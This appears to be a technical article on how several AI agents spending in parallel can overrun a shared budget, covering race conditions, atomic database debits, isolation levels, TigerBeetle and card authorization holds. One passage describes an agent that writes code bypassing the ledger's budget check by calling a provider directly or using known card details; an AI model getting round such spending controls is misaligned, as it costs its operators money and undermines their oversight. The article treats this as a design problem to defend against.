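# Enforcing a shared budget among AI agents that spend at the same time

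## How parallel agents overspend a budget that each of them checked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Agents search the web, run code and send messages, and increasingly they spend money on plane tickets, supplier orders or the model calls they need to run. Developers often run several agents at once on parts of one job and set a single spending limit, or shared budget, for the whole group. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) consider a user who allows an agent to spend at most $500. They point out that once this agent passes work on to other agents, a single program can no longer track the remaining budget by itself.

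Enforcing a limit on a single agent is simple. A program keeps a ledger, the authoritative record of the budget and every charge against it. Before each purchase, the program looks up the remaining budget (the limit minus what the agent has already spent or set aside) and allows the purchase if the price fits. When several agents run this code at the same time, they can together spend several times the limit, even though each check was correct when it ran.

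### Five tickets on a $500 budget

Suppose five agents share a $500 travel budget, and each has to buy one $200 plane ticket. Each agent reads the remaining budget, checks that the ticket fits, buys it, and then records the purchase. The agents start together, and nothing makes one wait for another. The times below are invented, but plausible for an agent that has to compare flights before it buys.

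| Time | Event | Remaining budget in the ledger | Money actually spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | All five agents read the ledger | $500 | $0 |
| 1 s | Each compares $200 with $500, and all five pass | $500 | $0 |
| 1–40 s | The agents compare flights and fill in booking forms | $500 | $0 |
| 40 s | The agents buy five tickets | $500 | $1,000 |
| 45 s | The agents record their purchases | −$500 | $1,000 |

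The group has spent $1,000 on a $500 budget. This is a check-then-spend race, in which several agents pass the same check before the ledger records any of their spending. It is called a race because the outcome depends on timing. If the agents had run one after another, the third would have seen only $100 left and stopped.

The ledger may not show the overspending. The −$500 in the last row assumes that each agent subtracts $200 from the ledger's current balance. If each agent instead calculates $500 − $200 itself and writes back the result, the ledger is set to $300 five times. It then shows $300 remaining when the agents have already overspent the budget by $500, and a sixth agent would also pass the check.

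If the check and the debit are instead atomic, they happen as a single step, and no other operation can come between them. The ledger then handles the five requests one at a time, even if they arrive in the same instant.

| Request | Remaining budget before | Result | Remaining budget after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $500 | $200 debited | $300 |
| Second | $300 | $200 debited | $100 |
| Third | $100 | Refused | $100 |
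| Fourth | $100 | Refused | $100 |
| Fifth | $100 | Refused | $100 |

Two agents buy tickets, three are refused, and $100 remains. Which two succeed depends only on the order of arrival, so the atomic step enforces the limit but doesn't select the most useful trips. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives a general form of the test. The ledger adds the new charge to what agents have already spent and set aside. If the sum exceeds the limit, the ledger denies the request; otherwise, it sets the new charge aside. The comparison and the update happen in one atomic block. For the third ticket, the sum is $400 + $200 = $600, which exceeds the $500 limit.

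The second trace also changes the order of events. In the first, agents did the slow work of choosing a flight after checking the budget but before recording what they spent. In the second, the money is deducted from the remaining budget before the purchase, so the other agents don't see an outdated balance, however long the agent then takes.

### Why careful agents and individual limits do not help

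None of the five agents misread the ledger or got its arithmetic wrong, so the overspending is not a reason to look for a better model. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that agents that each check only their own spending cannot protect a budget they share. If the budget is 10 units and nothing has been spent, two agents may each validly spend 6, for a total of 12. Showing everyone the running total is not enough either. In one of Heng's experiments, four out of five teams overspent with the live count in view, and timing alone does not explain that result.

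*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of failure on a live system where no money was involved. One agent had to repair every service running a faulty software version, while another had to set up a test copy of one of those services. The second agent read the version number before the repair, and the first listed the services to repair before the copy existed. Both reported success, but the copy ended up on the faulty version. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have given the right result. The paper attributes the failure to the way the agents' reads and writes interleaved, since neither agent had reasoned badly.

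Agents might avoid overspending by messaging one another before they act. The nearest evidence concerns deadlock, where agents block one another and none can proceed, so it applies only by analogy. In *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), five agents competed for shared items, and each needed two at once. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the deadlock rate was 90% without messages and 87% with one round of messages before acting. With the same model and three rounds, none of the 20 trials deadlocked.

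Limits on individual agents fail for a different reason, which is that no individual check includes the group's total spending. If each of the five travel agents has its own cap of $200, all five can respect it while the group spends $1,000. In Mohammadi's larger example, fifty procurement agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company tolerates $250,000 of exposure in a day. A supplier's price alert then makes it sensible for all fifty to buy at once. If each places one order at the cap, the orders total $2.5 million. Mohammadi counts as exposure only the part of an order that the company could not recover, but if that part is a quarter, as the simulation assumes on average, the exposure is still $625,000.

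Individual caps protect the shared budget if they add up to no more than that budget. For the travel agents, that means a cap of $100 each, which is too little to buy a ticket.

### An old fault with a longer gap

Computer security researchers have studied this fault for decades as the time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes the flaw as a program checking some property of an object, then acting as though the property still holds when it no longer does. The paper traces the flaw to security reports from 1976 and 1978.

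Bishop and Dilger's own cases involve files on Unix. A program with full system privileges checks whether a user may write to a file, and then opens that file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker deletes the file and puts a link to the system's password file under the same name. The program then opens the password file for writing without having checked whether the user may write to it. They call the time between the two steps the programming interval. The flaw is exploitable when such an interval exists and an untrusted party can use it to change what the check had established.

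The travel example meets both conditions. Between an agent's reading of the ledger and the recording of its purchase, there is an interval in which the other four agents can change the true balance. The agents cause the fault through their ordinary work, whereas the Unix flaw needs an attacker. Removing either condition removes the fault. An atomic debit eliminates the interval, and a private share of the budget prevents other agents from spending the money an agent has just checked. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the 1996 work to a protocol for payments by AI agents, and takes from it the rule that checking shared state and then acting on it requires either an atomic step or an explicit lock.

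The main difference is that the interval is much longer for agents. Two file operations may be only a few instructions apart, while an agent's interval usually includes a call to a language model. Lyu and colleagues estimate that a typical agent transaction takes seconds to minutes, compared with milliseconds for a database transaction. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) gives the same range for the time from reading to committing, and adds that nothing locks the information during that time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a median turn of about 45 seconds for its coding agent, Claude Code. In January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Turn length is only a rough proxy for the interval, because a turn may contain many reads and writes, or no spending at all.

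Programmers can easily leave a long interval between checking the budget and recording the spending without meaning to. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tests a program without a lock that checks the budget before a model call and records the spending after it. This order is natural because the price of a call depends on how much text the model produces, which is known only when the call ends.

A partial remedy is to check again just before acting. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate web browsers, where a page can change while the model is deciding what to click. Its safeguard looks for changes to the page immediately before the click, which shortens the interval between check and click from seconds to on the order of a hundred milliseconds. A travel agent could likewise reread the ledger just before paying. This would catch many conflicts if the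 other agents record their purchases promptly. It would miss conflicts where two agents reread the ledger within the same fraction of a second, which is likely when agents start together or react to the same alert. The paper traces the problem to the lack of any atomic check-and-use operation for web pages, but the owner of a ledger can provide one for the ledger.

### How far spending can run past the limit

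Suppose *N* agents each pass a check against the same remaining budget *R* before any of them records a purchase. Each purchase costs at most *R*, or it would have failed the check, so together the agents spend at most *N* × *R*. The budget covers *R* of this, so they can overspend by up to (*N* − 1) × *R*.

Five agents sharing $500 can overspend by at most 4 × $500 = $2,000, which happens if each buys a $500 ticket. If each buys a $200 ticket instead, they overspend by $500. At a fixed ticket price, the possible overspending grows as the remaining budget shrinks. Five $200 tickets exceed a remaining $300 by $700 and a remaining $200 by $800, which is the worst case of (*N* − 1) × *R*. Once less than $200 remains, every check fails and the agents can't overspend.

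In the formula, *N* counts passed checks, not agents, so an agent that launches three purchases in parallel counts three times. The formula also assumes that the agent pays the price it checked. If the final charge can be higher, as with a model call of unknown length, even a single agent can overspend.

A second measure suits a steady stream of small purchases. If purchases start at a constant rate and each reaches the ledger after a fixed delay, then at any moment the ledger is missing the purchases from the most recent stretch of that length. Average unrecorded spending is

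rate × delay × mean cost.

Google's spend caps for its Gemini models take effect after a delay of about ten minutes, and users pay for any overage in that time (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). Suppose a group of agents makes 120 calls a minute at an average of 5 cents each. In ten minutes they spend 120 × 10 × $0.05 = $60 that has not yet been recorded, so a $500 cap takes effect when they have spent about $560. Requests already under way add a little more, because they run to completion and are charged as usual (Google Cloud, *Manage spend cap budgets*).

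This second formula does not include the limit, so the same $60 could be 12% of a $500 budget or more than the whole of a $50 one. The rate is the least reliable of the three numbers. If a fault makes the agents repeat their calls ten times as fast, the unrecorded amount also rises tenfold, to $600.

### Terms for money that is neither spent nor free

During the race, the ledger does not record purchases that are under way. To account for them, the ledger can set aside an amount, called a reservation, before the spending happens, so that no other agent can use it. Suppose an agent does not yet know the exact fare and reserves $250. If the ticket costs $200, settlement replaces the reservation with the actual charge and returns the other $50 to the budget. If the agent buys nothing, release returns the whole $250. Mohammadi calls the three operations reserve, confirm and cancel.

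Overspending means total charges beyond the limit. The opposite error is a false refusal, which turns down a purchase that the budget could in fact have covered. Imagine that two agents have reserved $250 each, so that nothing remains, and a third asks for $100 for a train ticket. The ledger refuses. Both flights then settle at $200, and the $100 that would have paid for the train goes unused. (The three refusals in the atomic trace were not false, because $100 could not have bought a $200 ticket.)

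A partition is a network failure that leaves parts of a system running but unable to communicate. If the travel budget has one copy of its ledger in London and another in Singapore, and the link between them fails, both copies still show $500. Each copy can then check and debit atomically and approve one ticket, for a total of $800. Zhu and Wang describe the smallest case, in which a single unit is left and two branches that cannot reach each other both read 1, pass the check and spend it. When the connection returns, both copies can end up showing a balance of 0, which looks right even though two units were spent.

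### Four views on what to do

Engineers disagree about how to prevent the race, or whether to prevent it at all. Their proposals come down to four:

- Debit one ledger atomically, so that every purchase passes through a single record that checks and subtracts in one step.
- Hold an estimate and settle later, so that the ledger reserves a likely amount before the work starts and corrects it once the actual charge arrives.
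- Divide the budget in advance into sub-allocations, parts of the budget that only one agent or one copy of the ledger may spend.
- Record spending afterwards and limit the loss, so that agents never wait for approval and the operator keeps the possible overrun small enough to bear.

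## The case for one ledger that checks and debits in a single step

Sending every purchase through one ledger with atomic debits is the most direct way to stop the race. The balance can't drop below zero, no matter how many agents there are or how long each one takes to decide. As long as prices are known, nobody has to forecast how much each agent will need.

One ledger also lets every agent draw on the whole budget. If each of the five agents had a separate $100 cap, none could fly. With one ledger, two can fly and any of the five can spend the remaining $100 on a train.

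Microsoft ran into the problem with separate counts while building TokenOps, a system that caps what an agent run may spend on model calls. Its test used two agents in separate processes, one to research and one to summarize, with a joint cap of $2. Each process kept its own count in memory, starting from zero, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. Moving the count into one shared ledger fixed this in the test because the researcher finished spending before the summarizer began. When agents spend at the same time, the ledger also has to check and debit in a single step.

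### Three ways to make the step atomic

In a database, the shortest method is a conditional update, which subtracts a cost *c* only where the remaining budget is at least *c*. For a $200 ticket:

```sql
UPDATE budgets
SET remaining = remaining - 200
WHERE name = 'travel' AND remaining >= 200;
```

The database reports how many rows the statement changed. One row means the debit went through and the agent may buy, and zero rows means the debit was refused. The program has to check this number, because an update that changes no rows doesn't raise an error, and a program that skipped the check would buy the ticket even after a refusal.

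Suppose the five travel agents send this statement at the same moment to PostgreSQL, an open-source database, on its default settings. All five statements find the row at $500. One locks the row and writes $300 while the other four wait. According to PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation*, a statement that has waited tests its WHERE clause again on the updated row. The next agent's statement therefore compares $200 with $300, passes, and writes $100. The other three compare $200 with $100 and change nothing. The ledger has approved two tickets, and no agent had to read the balance separately.

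Compare-and-set reaches the same result without making any agent wait. To spend $200, an agent reads the $500 balance and asks the store to write $300 only if the balance is still $500. If another agent has already changed the balance, the write fails and the agent starts again from the new value. When all five agents collide, one write succeeds and four fail. Those four reread the balance as $300 and try again, and one succeeds. The last three find only $100 left and give up, so the two debits take nine attempted writes in total.

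Whichever method a developer picks, the condition itself has to be right. A package for the Go programming language, pkg.go.dev's *budget* (2026), reserves money for agents with compare-and-set, but its documented test is whether the total spent and reserved has reached the limit yet, not whether the new amount fits. Under that rule, a third $200 ticket passes because $400 is below $500, and the total rises to $600. The step is atomic and the budget is still overspent. (The package is no longer in the latest version of its module.)

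The third method is a lock around ordinary code. The program takes the lock, reads the balance, compares it with the amount requested, writes the reservation and releases the lock. Khan compared this program with an unlocked version, with several agents spending from one budget. The unlocked version overspent in 30 of 30 trials and the locked one in none. But a lock inside one program doesn't stop an agent in another process, such as Microsoft's summarizer, from overspending. That requires a lock in the shared database, which SQL provides as `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE`, a read that also locks the row.

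### Database settings that still permit the race

A database transaction may not solve the problem, though many programmers expect it to. A transaction is a group of statements that the database commits or cancels as a unit. How well it shields those statements from other transactions depends on a setting called the isolation level, and the default is often too weak.

*ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) describes a function that reads an account balance of $100, checks that it covers a withdrawal of $99, and writes back the difference. Two copies running at the same time can both pass the check and pay out $198 in total. Putting the function inside a transaction doesn't prevent this at the Read Committed isolation level, which is PostgreSQL's default. A plain read there returns the latest committed balance without locking it, so both copies can still read $100.

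The second write in this example also erases the first, a fault known as a lost update. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) illustrates it with two transactions that both read a balance of 100. One adds 20 and commits, then the other adds 30 to the 100 it read earlier, so the final balance is 130 instead of 150. The travel ledger could show $300 after five purchases for the same reason.

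PostgreSQL's next level, Repeatable Read, prevents lost updates. It implements snapshot isolation, in which each transaction reads the database as it stood when the transaction began. A transaction cannot commit if another has since changed a row that it also tries to change, so the second withdrawal fails with an error. The program then has to run the whole transaction again, and this time it reads the new balance and rejects the withdrawal.

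That protection covers only transactions that write to the same row. Suppose a team keeps $300 in a row for flights and $200 in a row for hotels, and allows either to go negative as long as the sum does not. Two agents each read both rows and find $500 in total. One then takes $400 from the flights row and the other takes $400 from the hotels row. They wrote to different rows, so both transactions commit, and the team has spent $800. Berenson and colleagues named this fault write skew.

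The same thing happens in a ledger that stores one row per charge and adds up the charges to find what is left. In an example from Berenson and colleagues, the tasks in a job may take no more than 8 hours in total. Two transactions each find 7 hours booked and add a 1-hour task, and snapshot isolation accepts both. In the travel case, five agents would each add up the charges, find nothing spent, and insert a $200 row, and all five inserts would commit.

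At the strictest isolation level, Serializable, the database guarantees the same result as running the transactions one at a time in some order. PostgreSQL detects combinations of reads and writes that could break this guarantee and cancels one of the transactions, which the program must then retry.

| How the program debits the budget | Read Committed | Repeatable Read | Serializable |
|---|---|---|---|
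| Conditional update of one row | Safe | Safe, with retries | Safe, with retries |
| Reads one row, then writes back a new balance | Can overspend | Safe, with retries | Safe, with retries |
| Adds up separate rows, then inserts a charge | Can overspend | Can overspend | Safe, with retries |
| Checks in one transaction, debits in another | Can overspend | Can overspend | Can overspend |

The last row of the table matters most in practice. Warszawski and Bailis examined 12 online-shop programs, used on about two million websites, and found 22 flaws of this kind. In three of the programs, a customer could buy one gift card and spend it any number of times by sending checkouts simultaneously. Seventeen of the 22 flaws were present even at the strongest isolation level available, because the programmers had put the wrong statements inside the transaction or hadn't used one at all. An agent framework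 that checks the budget, calls a model and then records the cost is likely to make the same mistake, since developers generally don't want to keep a transaction open during a model call.

Choosing Serializable everywhere would remove the other faults, but *Aurora DSQL* (Brooker, van der Merwe and colleagues, 2026) reports that few customers of Amazon's older Aurora databases run it in production. The paper describes a new Amazon database that offers only snapshot isolation. For rules that snapshot isolation can't enforce, it suggests locking reads, or a table design in which any two transactions that could break the rule together must write to the same row. For a budget, that design means storing the remaining amount in a single row that every debit must update. Locking the individual charges would not be enough, because a lock on existing rows does not stop another agent from inserting a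 new one.

The name of an isolation level can also mislead. Jepsen, a project that tests databases against their documented guarantees, found that Amazon's hosted PostgreSQL clusters appeared to provide slightly less than snapshot isolation at Repeatable Read, even when healthy. One advantage of a conditional update on a single row is that it depends little on these distinctions. Developers often build their own coordination in application code instead. *Ad Hoc Transactions in Web Applications* counts 91 such schemes in eight popular open-source programs, 71 of them in critical roles. Each scheme protects the data only if all the code that touches that data follows it.

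### Budgets inside budgets

Companies usually have more than one spending limit. An agent may have $250 for a trip, its team $500 for the week, and the organisation $20,000 for the month. A $200 ticket has to fit within all three limits, and the ledger must debit all three or none.

If the ledger debits the three levels one after another, a refusal partway through leaves some balances wrong. Suppose the ledger debits $200 for a ticket from the agent's budget, reducing it from $250 to $50, and then finds only $100 left in the team's budget. The agent can't buy the ticket, but its balance shows $200 as spent. Unless something restores that money, the ledger will later refuse purchases that the agent could afford. Checking all three levels first and debiting them afterwards is no better, because it brings back the check-then-spend race at every level.

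In a SQL database, the remedy is to put three conditional updates in one transaction and cancel it unless each update changed exactly one row. All programs should debit the levels in the same order. Otherwise, one purchase may lock the team's row and wait for the organisation's while another locks the organisation's row and waits for the team's, and neither can proceed. Debiting the agent first, then the team, then the organisation also means the program locks the busiest row last and holds it for the shortest time.

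The organisation's row is the busiest because every purchase goes through it. If 50 teams each make 10 debits a second, that row has to process 500 a second.

### How many debits one account can take

Debits to a single row have to take turns, so the time for which each one holds the row sets the maximum rate:

debits per second = 1 ÷ seconds the lock is held.

A lock held for 5 milliseconds allows 200 debits a second. That is too few for the 500 in the example above, but plenty for most groups of agents. If each agent makes a model call every 10 seconds, and each call uses the ledger twice, once to reserve money and once to settle, 200 operations a second would serve up to 1,000 agents. The practical number is somewhat lower because queues build up before a row reaches its maximum rate.

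If the lock is also held through a 10-second model call, the ledger allows only one call every 10 seconds, which is 2,000 times slower than locking only for the check and the reservation. If five agents start together, the last waits 40 seconds before its call can begin. With the shorter lock, it waits 20 milliseconds, and the five calls then run side by side. The system should therefore lock the row, check it, set the amount aside, and unlock it before calling the model or booking the flight.

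Locks held for a long time also fail badly. Brooker and colleagues say that lock contention and clients that got stuck while holding a lock have frequently caused outages at Amazon. They mention several incident reviews in which an operator had gone to lunch with a lock still held. An agent that stalls during a booking while holding a lock would similarly block every other agent in its group.

Aurora DSQL avoids locks during a transaction and checks for conflicts only at commit, so a stuck client can't block anyone. But when several transactions change the same row at once, only one commits and the rest must retry, so a heavily used row is still a bottleneck. In Brooker and colleagues' measurements, 99% of commits took no longer than 7.4 milliseconds within one region and about 30 milliseconds with data in two regions. If each debit took that long and had to wait for the previous one to commit,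 a single row could handle about 135 debits a second in one region and 33 with data in two. These estimates are cautious because most commits are faster. The database also fails any transaction that tries to read more than five minutes after it began, which rules out keeping one open while an agent works.

If 100 agents use compare-and-set on one row at the same instant, and in each round only one succeeds and the rest retry, they need 100 + 99 + ... + 1 = 5,050 attempts to complete 100 debits. Conditional updates that wait in line need only 100, so they are the better choice for a budget that many agents debit at once.

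### TigerBeetle, a ledger built for this work

Banks and brokerages have the same bottleneck on a larger scale, with few accounts and a great many transfers. TigerBeetle, a database designed for them, stores only accounts and transfers between accounts. *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* (Kingsbury, 2025) explains that the database handles busy accounts by sending all writes through one processor core on one machine, in batches of up to 8,190, instead of locking individual accounts. Other machines keep copies. Throughput is limited to what the one machine handling writes can do, but an agent can't block the ledger during a model call, even by mistake, because a client can't keep a transaction open from one request to the next.

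The spending limit is a flag on the account. As TigerBeetle's *Account* defines it, the database rejects any transfer for which

pending debits + posted debits + new amount > posted credits.

Posted amounts are final and pending debits are reservations, so this is the same test Mohammadi describes. The operator sets up the travel budget by crediting an account with $500 and turning the flag on. The database then rejects the third $200 reservation.

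A reservation is a pending transfer. According to TigerBeetle's *Two-Phase Transfers*, the database checks the limit when the client creates the pending transfer, not when the money moves. For an account with 100 in credits and 70 already spent, the database immediately rejects a pending transfer of 50. If the reservation succeeds, the client can then post all or part of the amount, cancel the reservation, or let it expire. It can do only one of these, and only once, so a single reservation can't pay for two tickets.

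The same design can handle nested budgets. A client can link several transfers into a chain, and TigerBeetle's *Linked Events* specifies that the transfers in a chain all succeed or all fail, so one chain can debit the agent, the team and the organisation together. If the chain fails, the transfer that caused the failure returns its own error code and the others return a generic one, so the program can report which level ran out of money.

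Kingsbury tested these guarantees for Jepsen in a study that TigerBeetle's developers paid for. He ran clusters of three to six machines while crashing and pausing them, cutting their network links, changing their clocks and corrupting their disks. He then compared the results with a detailed model of what the database should have done. By version 0.16.30, TigerBeetle appeared to meet its claim of strong serializability, under which every request takes effect as if requests ran one at a time, in an order consistent with real time. A shared budget needs this property, and the faults in the tests were far harsher than most agent systems will meet. Such tests still can't prove that no bugs remain.

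The study found two errors in the data that the database returned. One was trivial and concerned a debugging feature. In the more serious one, searches with more than one filter often left out matching records, even on healthy clusters. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) calls this error surprising because four of the company's own automated test programs covered that part of the code. An agent system that calculated its spending by searching for past transfers could miss some of them and overestimate its remaining budget. The balance flag uses running totals on the account rather than such searches. Version 0.16.17 fixed the error.

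Most of the other problems concerned availability. Kingsbury recorded seven crashes. In one test, killing one of three machines raised response times from at most 50 milliseconds to about 100 seconds, where they stayed for more than 15 minutes, until he restarted the machine. The developers reworked this part of the system by version 0.16.43. (The discussion of coordination costs covers what agents should do while a ledger is slow or unreachable.) Before version 0.16.43, there was also no safe way to replace a machine that had lost its data. An undocumented workaround lost five confirmed transfers in one run. In a budget ledger, losing a debit makes spent money look available again.

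The study left two gaps that affect reservations. TigerBeetle's client software repeated failed requests forever without reporting an error, so an agent whose request stalled could not tell whether its money was already reserved. This was the only problem still open when the study ended. Kingsbury also had no robust way to test the expiry of pending transfers, because the database may by design return the money some time after the deadline. Operators who use expiry to recover money from crashed agents therefore depend on the least tested part of the mechanism.

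### Spending that never reaches the ledger

The main objection to this approach is that a ledger limits only the spending that passes through it. If a travel agent knows the company's card number, it can buy a ticket on an airline's website without going through the ledger. The company can then overspend even though the ledger's arithmetic is correct. Zhu and Wang acknowledge this. Their proofs assume that every protected payment goes through a gateway, a service between the agents and the outside world that refuses any payment without a valid reservation.

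Giving agents tokens with built-in spending limits is not a substitute for a shared ledger. Zhu and Wang discuss one such scheme, AIP, in which an agent can pass on a token only with the same or a lower dollar ceiling. The ceiling is not a running balance, so, like any individual cap, it doesn't account for what other agents spend.

Developers can put the check in four places, and each leaves a different way around it.

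| Where the check stands | What it covers | If the agent has direct credentials | If there is a second way to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own code | Every call or purchase that the developer has wrapped in the check | The agent can call the service directly and skip the check | Missed, unless the developer wraps that route too |
| A gateway | Every request sent through the gateway | The agent can go around the gateway | Missed, unless that route also runs through the gateway |
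| The model provider | All use of one account with that provider | Still counted, if the credentials belong to the same account | Missed: other providers and all ordinary purchases |
| The payment network | All charges to one card or wallet | Still checked, if the agent uses the same card or wallet | Missed: other cards, bank transfers and invoices |

A check in the agent's own code has the best information because it can identify which task a call belongs to, and it can block the call before any work starts. It is also the easiest to bypass, since a single library that opens its own connection to the model provider avoids it. An agent that writes and runs code could do this without intending to evade the budget, because the direct call was the obvious way to finish the task.

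A gateway is harder to get around if it alone holds the credentials, but it may be unable to identify which budget to debit. Microsoft points out that typical gateways keep budgets per access key, team or user, whereas one agent run may use several keys, providers and processes. Microsoft's remedy is to attach a run identifier to every call, so that all the run's calls count against one budget. A strict check then requires one trip to the shared ledger per call. By default, TokenOps instead reads a local copy and corrects it afterwards, which gives up the exactness a single ledger is meant to provide.

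Model providers and payment networks make the last check on spending, and an agent can't avoid it if it wants to use that account. But they know much less about what the spending is for. A provider's cap can't cover plane tickets, and it may take effect late, as Google's does by about ten minutes. On the payment side, Khan describes ATXP, a service that rejects an agent's request with a "payment required" code once the agent's wallet is empty. This stops the purchase, but only after the agent has done the work of preparing it, and one wallet's balance can't reflect the separate limits of an agent, a team and an organisation.

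For the travel budget, the safest arrangement is to keep the card details in a booking service, away from the agents. The service books a ticket only against a reservation in the ledger. The operator also has to close other ways to spend, such as an airline account with a saved card or a hotel that invoices the company. A $500 limit on the card itself caps the loss if someone overlooks a route that uses that card. It doesn't cover invoiced spending, which the company will discover only when it compares its bills with the ledger.

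## The case for holding an estimated amount and settling later

An atomic debit subtracts a known amount, but many purchases have no final price until they are over. Examples include model calls, hotel bills, which depend on what the guest orders, and fares, which can change between the search and the payment page. The agent still needs permission before it starts, because nobody can return a finished model call or a night spent in a hotel.

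A ledger that waits for the actual price before debiting anything brings back the check-then-spend race, in which several agents see the same balance and can together overspend it. The ledger can instead check the balance and reserve an estimated amount in one atomic step, then settle when the actual charge arrives. The limit holds even if the estimates are inaccurate, as long as none is lower than the actual charge.

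### Why the limit holds

Let *L* be the limit, *S* the total of settled charges and *H* the total of open reservations. The ledger maintains one rule:

*S* + *H* ≤ *L*

Each new reservation of *h* has to pass the atomic test already described, *S* + *H* + *h* ≤ *L*. When the actual charge *a* arrives, settlement subtracts *h* from the reservations and adds *a* to the settled charges, so the total changes by *a* − *h*. A release lowers the total by *h*. As long as no charge exceeds its reservation, only a new reservation can raise the total, so the ledger only has to check the limit when it makes one.

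All of this depends on the actual charge *a* not exceeding the held amount *h*. If an agent reserves $250 and is charged $280, settlement raises the total by $30, and the group overspends if other agents have already reserved the rest of the budget. The method requires either a way to stop purchases from exceeding their reservations or a policy for handling the excess.

A reservation passes through these states:

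| State | What has happened | Effect on the remaining budget |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | An agent has asked for an amount, and the ledger has not answered | None |
| Held | The ledger has accepted the request | Falls by the estimate |
| Settled | The actual charge has replaced the estimate | Rises by any unused part |
| Released | The agent has cancelled the purchase | Rises by the whole estimate |
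| Expired | A time limit has passed with no charge and no cancellation | Rises by the whole estimate |

A reservation can end in any of the last three states. Expiry is the risky one, since a charge may still arrive after the money has gone back to the budget. (The discussion of when to release a reservation deals with that case.)

Suppose each of the five travel agents expects to pay about $200 for a ticket, but baggage and booking fees could raise the price to $250. Each agent asks to reserve $250 from the shared budget.

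| Event | Settled | Reserved | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first agent reserves $250 | $0 | $250 | $250 |
| The second agent reserves $250 | $0 | $500 | $0 |
| The other three ask, and the ledger refuses them | $0 | $500 | $0 |
| The first agent buys a ticket for $180 | $180 | $250 | $70 |
| The second agent finds no seats and cancels | $180 | $0 | $320 |
| The third agent asks again and reserves $250 | $180 | $250 | $70 |
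| The third agent buys a ticket for $210 | $390 | $0 | $110 |

Settled charges and reservations together never exceed $500. The third agent's first refusal was false, because the budget could have covered its ticket all along, but the refusal was also temporary. The agent had a reason to ask again only because the first two purchases were not yet final.

### How a card purchase moves from hold to charge

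Payment cards are the most familiar example. A purchase involves the merchant, the merchant's bank (the acquirer), a network such as Visa, and the bank that gave the customer the card (the issuer). The issuer keeps the account, so it acts as the ledger.

Hotels rarely know the final bill when a guest arrives, so they hold an estimated amount on a card and settle later. Suppose a travel agent books a room on a card with $500 available.

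1. The hotel expects a bill of $300 and sends an estimated authorization request for that amount to its acquirer. The acquirer passes it to Visa, and Visa passes it to the issuer.
2. The issuer compares $300 with the $500 available and approves the request. It places an authorization hold on the account, which leaves $200 available. No money has moved yet.
3. The guest stays an extra night, and the hotel requests an incremental authorization for another $120. The issuer checks again and approves. The hold is now $420, and $80 is available.
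4. The guest checks out with a bill of $390. The hotel sends a partial reversal, which reduces the hold to $390 and leaves $110 available.
5. The acquirer submits the final charge through Visa, a step called clearing. The issuer matches the charge to the hold, removes the hold and posts $390 to the account. The customer still has $110 available.
6. The issuer pays the acquirer, and the acquirer pays the hotel.

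Card companies call the last step settlement. In a budget ledger, the corresponding step is clearing, when the actual charge replaces the hold.

Visa's rulebook (2024) requires a merchant's estimate to be a genuine estimate of what the customer will spend, with no margin for damage, theft, insurance or tips. The merchant must tell the customer the amount and warn that further requests may follow. The merchant can make an incremental request only after an estimate has been approved, and the request must carry the same transaction identifier.

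Visa's *Authorization and Reversal Processing Requirements for Merchants* (2023) warns that issuers may be unable to connect a charge with its hold when identifiers are missing or don't match. The money then stays on hold for longer, or the same purchase counts against the account twice. In the hotel example, a $390 charge and a $390 hold would together block $780 on a $500 card. Duplicate holds happen with flights too. In April 2022, a customer of the Australian airline Qantas reported 14 pending transactions, totalling A$42,000, for a booking that should have cost about A$3,500. Qantas said it had not charged customers more than once and blamed a delay in releasing holds.

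One authorization can also cover several charges. Visa allows this for airlines, cruise lines and US railways, and for online shops that send an order in several parcels. A budget ledger may need to do the same. TigerBeetle's pending transfers can be posted only once, so an agent whose supplier bills separately for each parcel would need a reservation for each parcel.

### How long the money can stay on hold

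Since 13 April 2024, Visa has set a single maximum time from authorization to clearing.

| Purchase | Maximum time |
|---|---|
| Remote purchase that the cardholder starts | 10 days |
| The same, with a special flag for extended authorization (not for US merchants) | 30 days |
| Hotel, cruise or car hire with an estimated authorization | 30 days |
| Other rentals, such as boats or tools, with an estimated authorization | 10 days |
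| Most other in-person purchases | 5 days |
| Purchase that the merchant starts, such as a monthly subscription | 5 days |

These are calendar days, counted from the date of the authorization. The limits differ in some countries, such as Japan, which allows 30 days for all domestic purchases, and India, which allows two or four. An incremental authorization increases the authorized amount but doesn't extend the time limit, so a hotel has to close the bill of a guest who stays longer than 30 days and request a new authorization.

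The ten-day limit probably applies to most tickets that an AI agent buys. TD's *Changes to Visa Rules on Maximum Allowed Time Frames*, a bank's notice to merchants, describes a cardholder-initiated purchase as one where the cardholder typically enters card details on the merchant's website. An agent that fills in an airline's payment form does the same on the cardholder's behalf.

Before April 2024, merchants had one deadline for completing a purchase and acquirers had another for clearing it. Visa's *Authorization Framework Will Be Updated To Simplify Authorization Processing Time Frames* (2023) explains that issuers wanted simpler limits, while some merchants wanted to keep an approval for longer. Visa also began adding an expected clearing date to each authorization, so an issuer knows from the start how long it may have to hold the money. Older guides still give the old limits, such as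 31 days for hotels and seven for remote purchases. The new limits appear to be unchanged, since no different ones are mentioned in Visa's merchant news from September 2025 to May 2026 or in PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release*, which lists the card networks' main changes for that autumn.

A merchant must reverse the unused part of a hold rather than leave it in place until its deadline. If the final price is lower than the authorized amount, the merchant must reverse the difference within 24 hours of completing the purchase. If the purchase is cancelled, it must reverse the whole amount within 24 hours of the cancellation. If the approval expires without a cancellation, the 24 hours start at the expiry.

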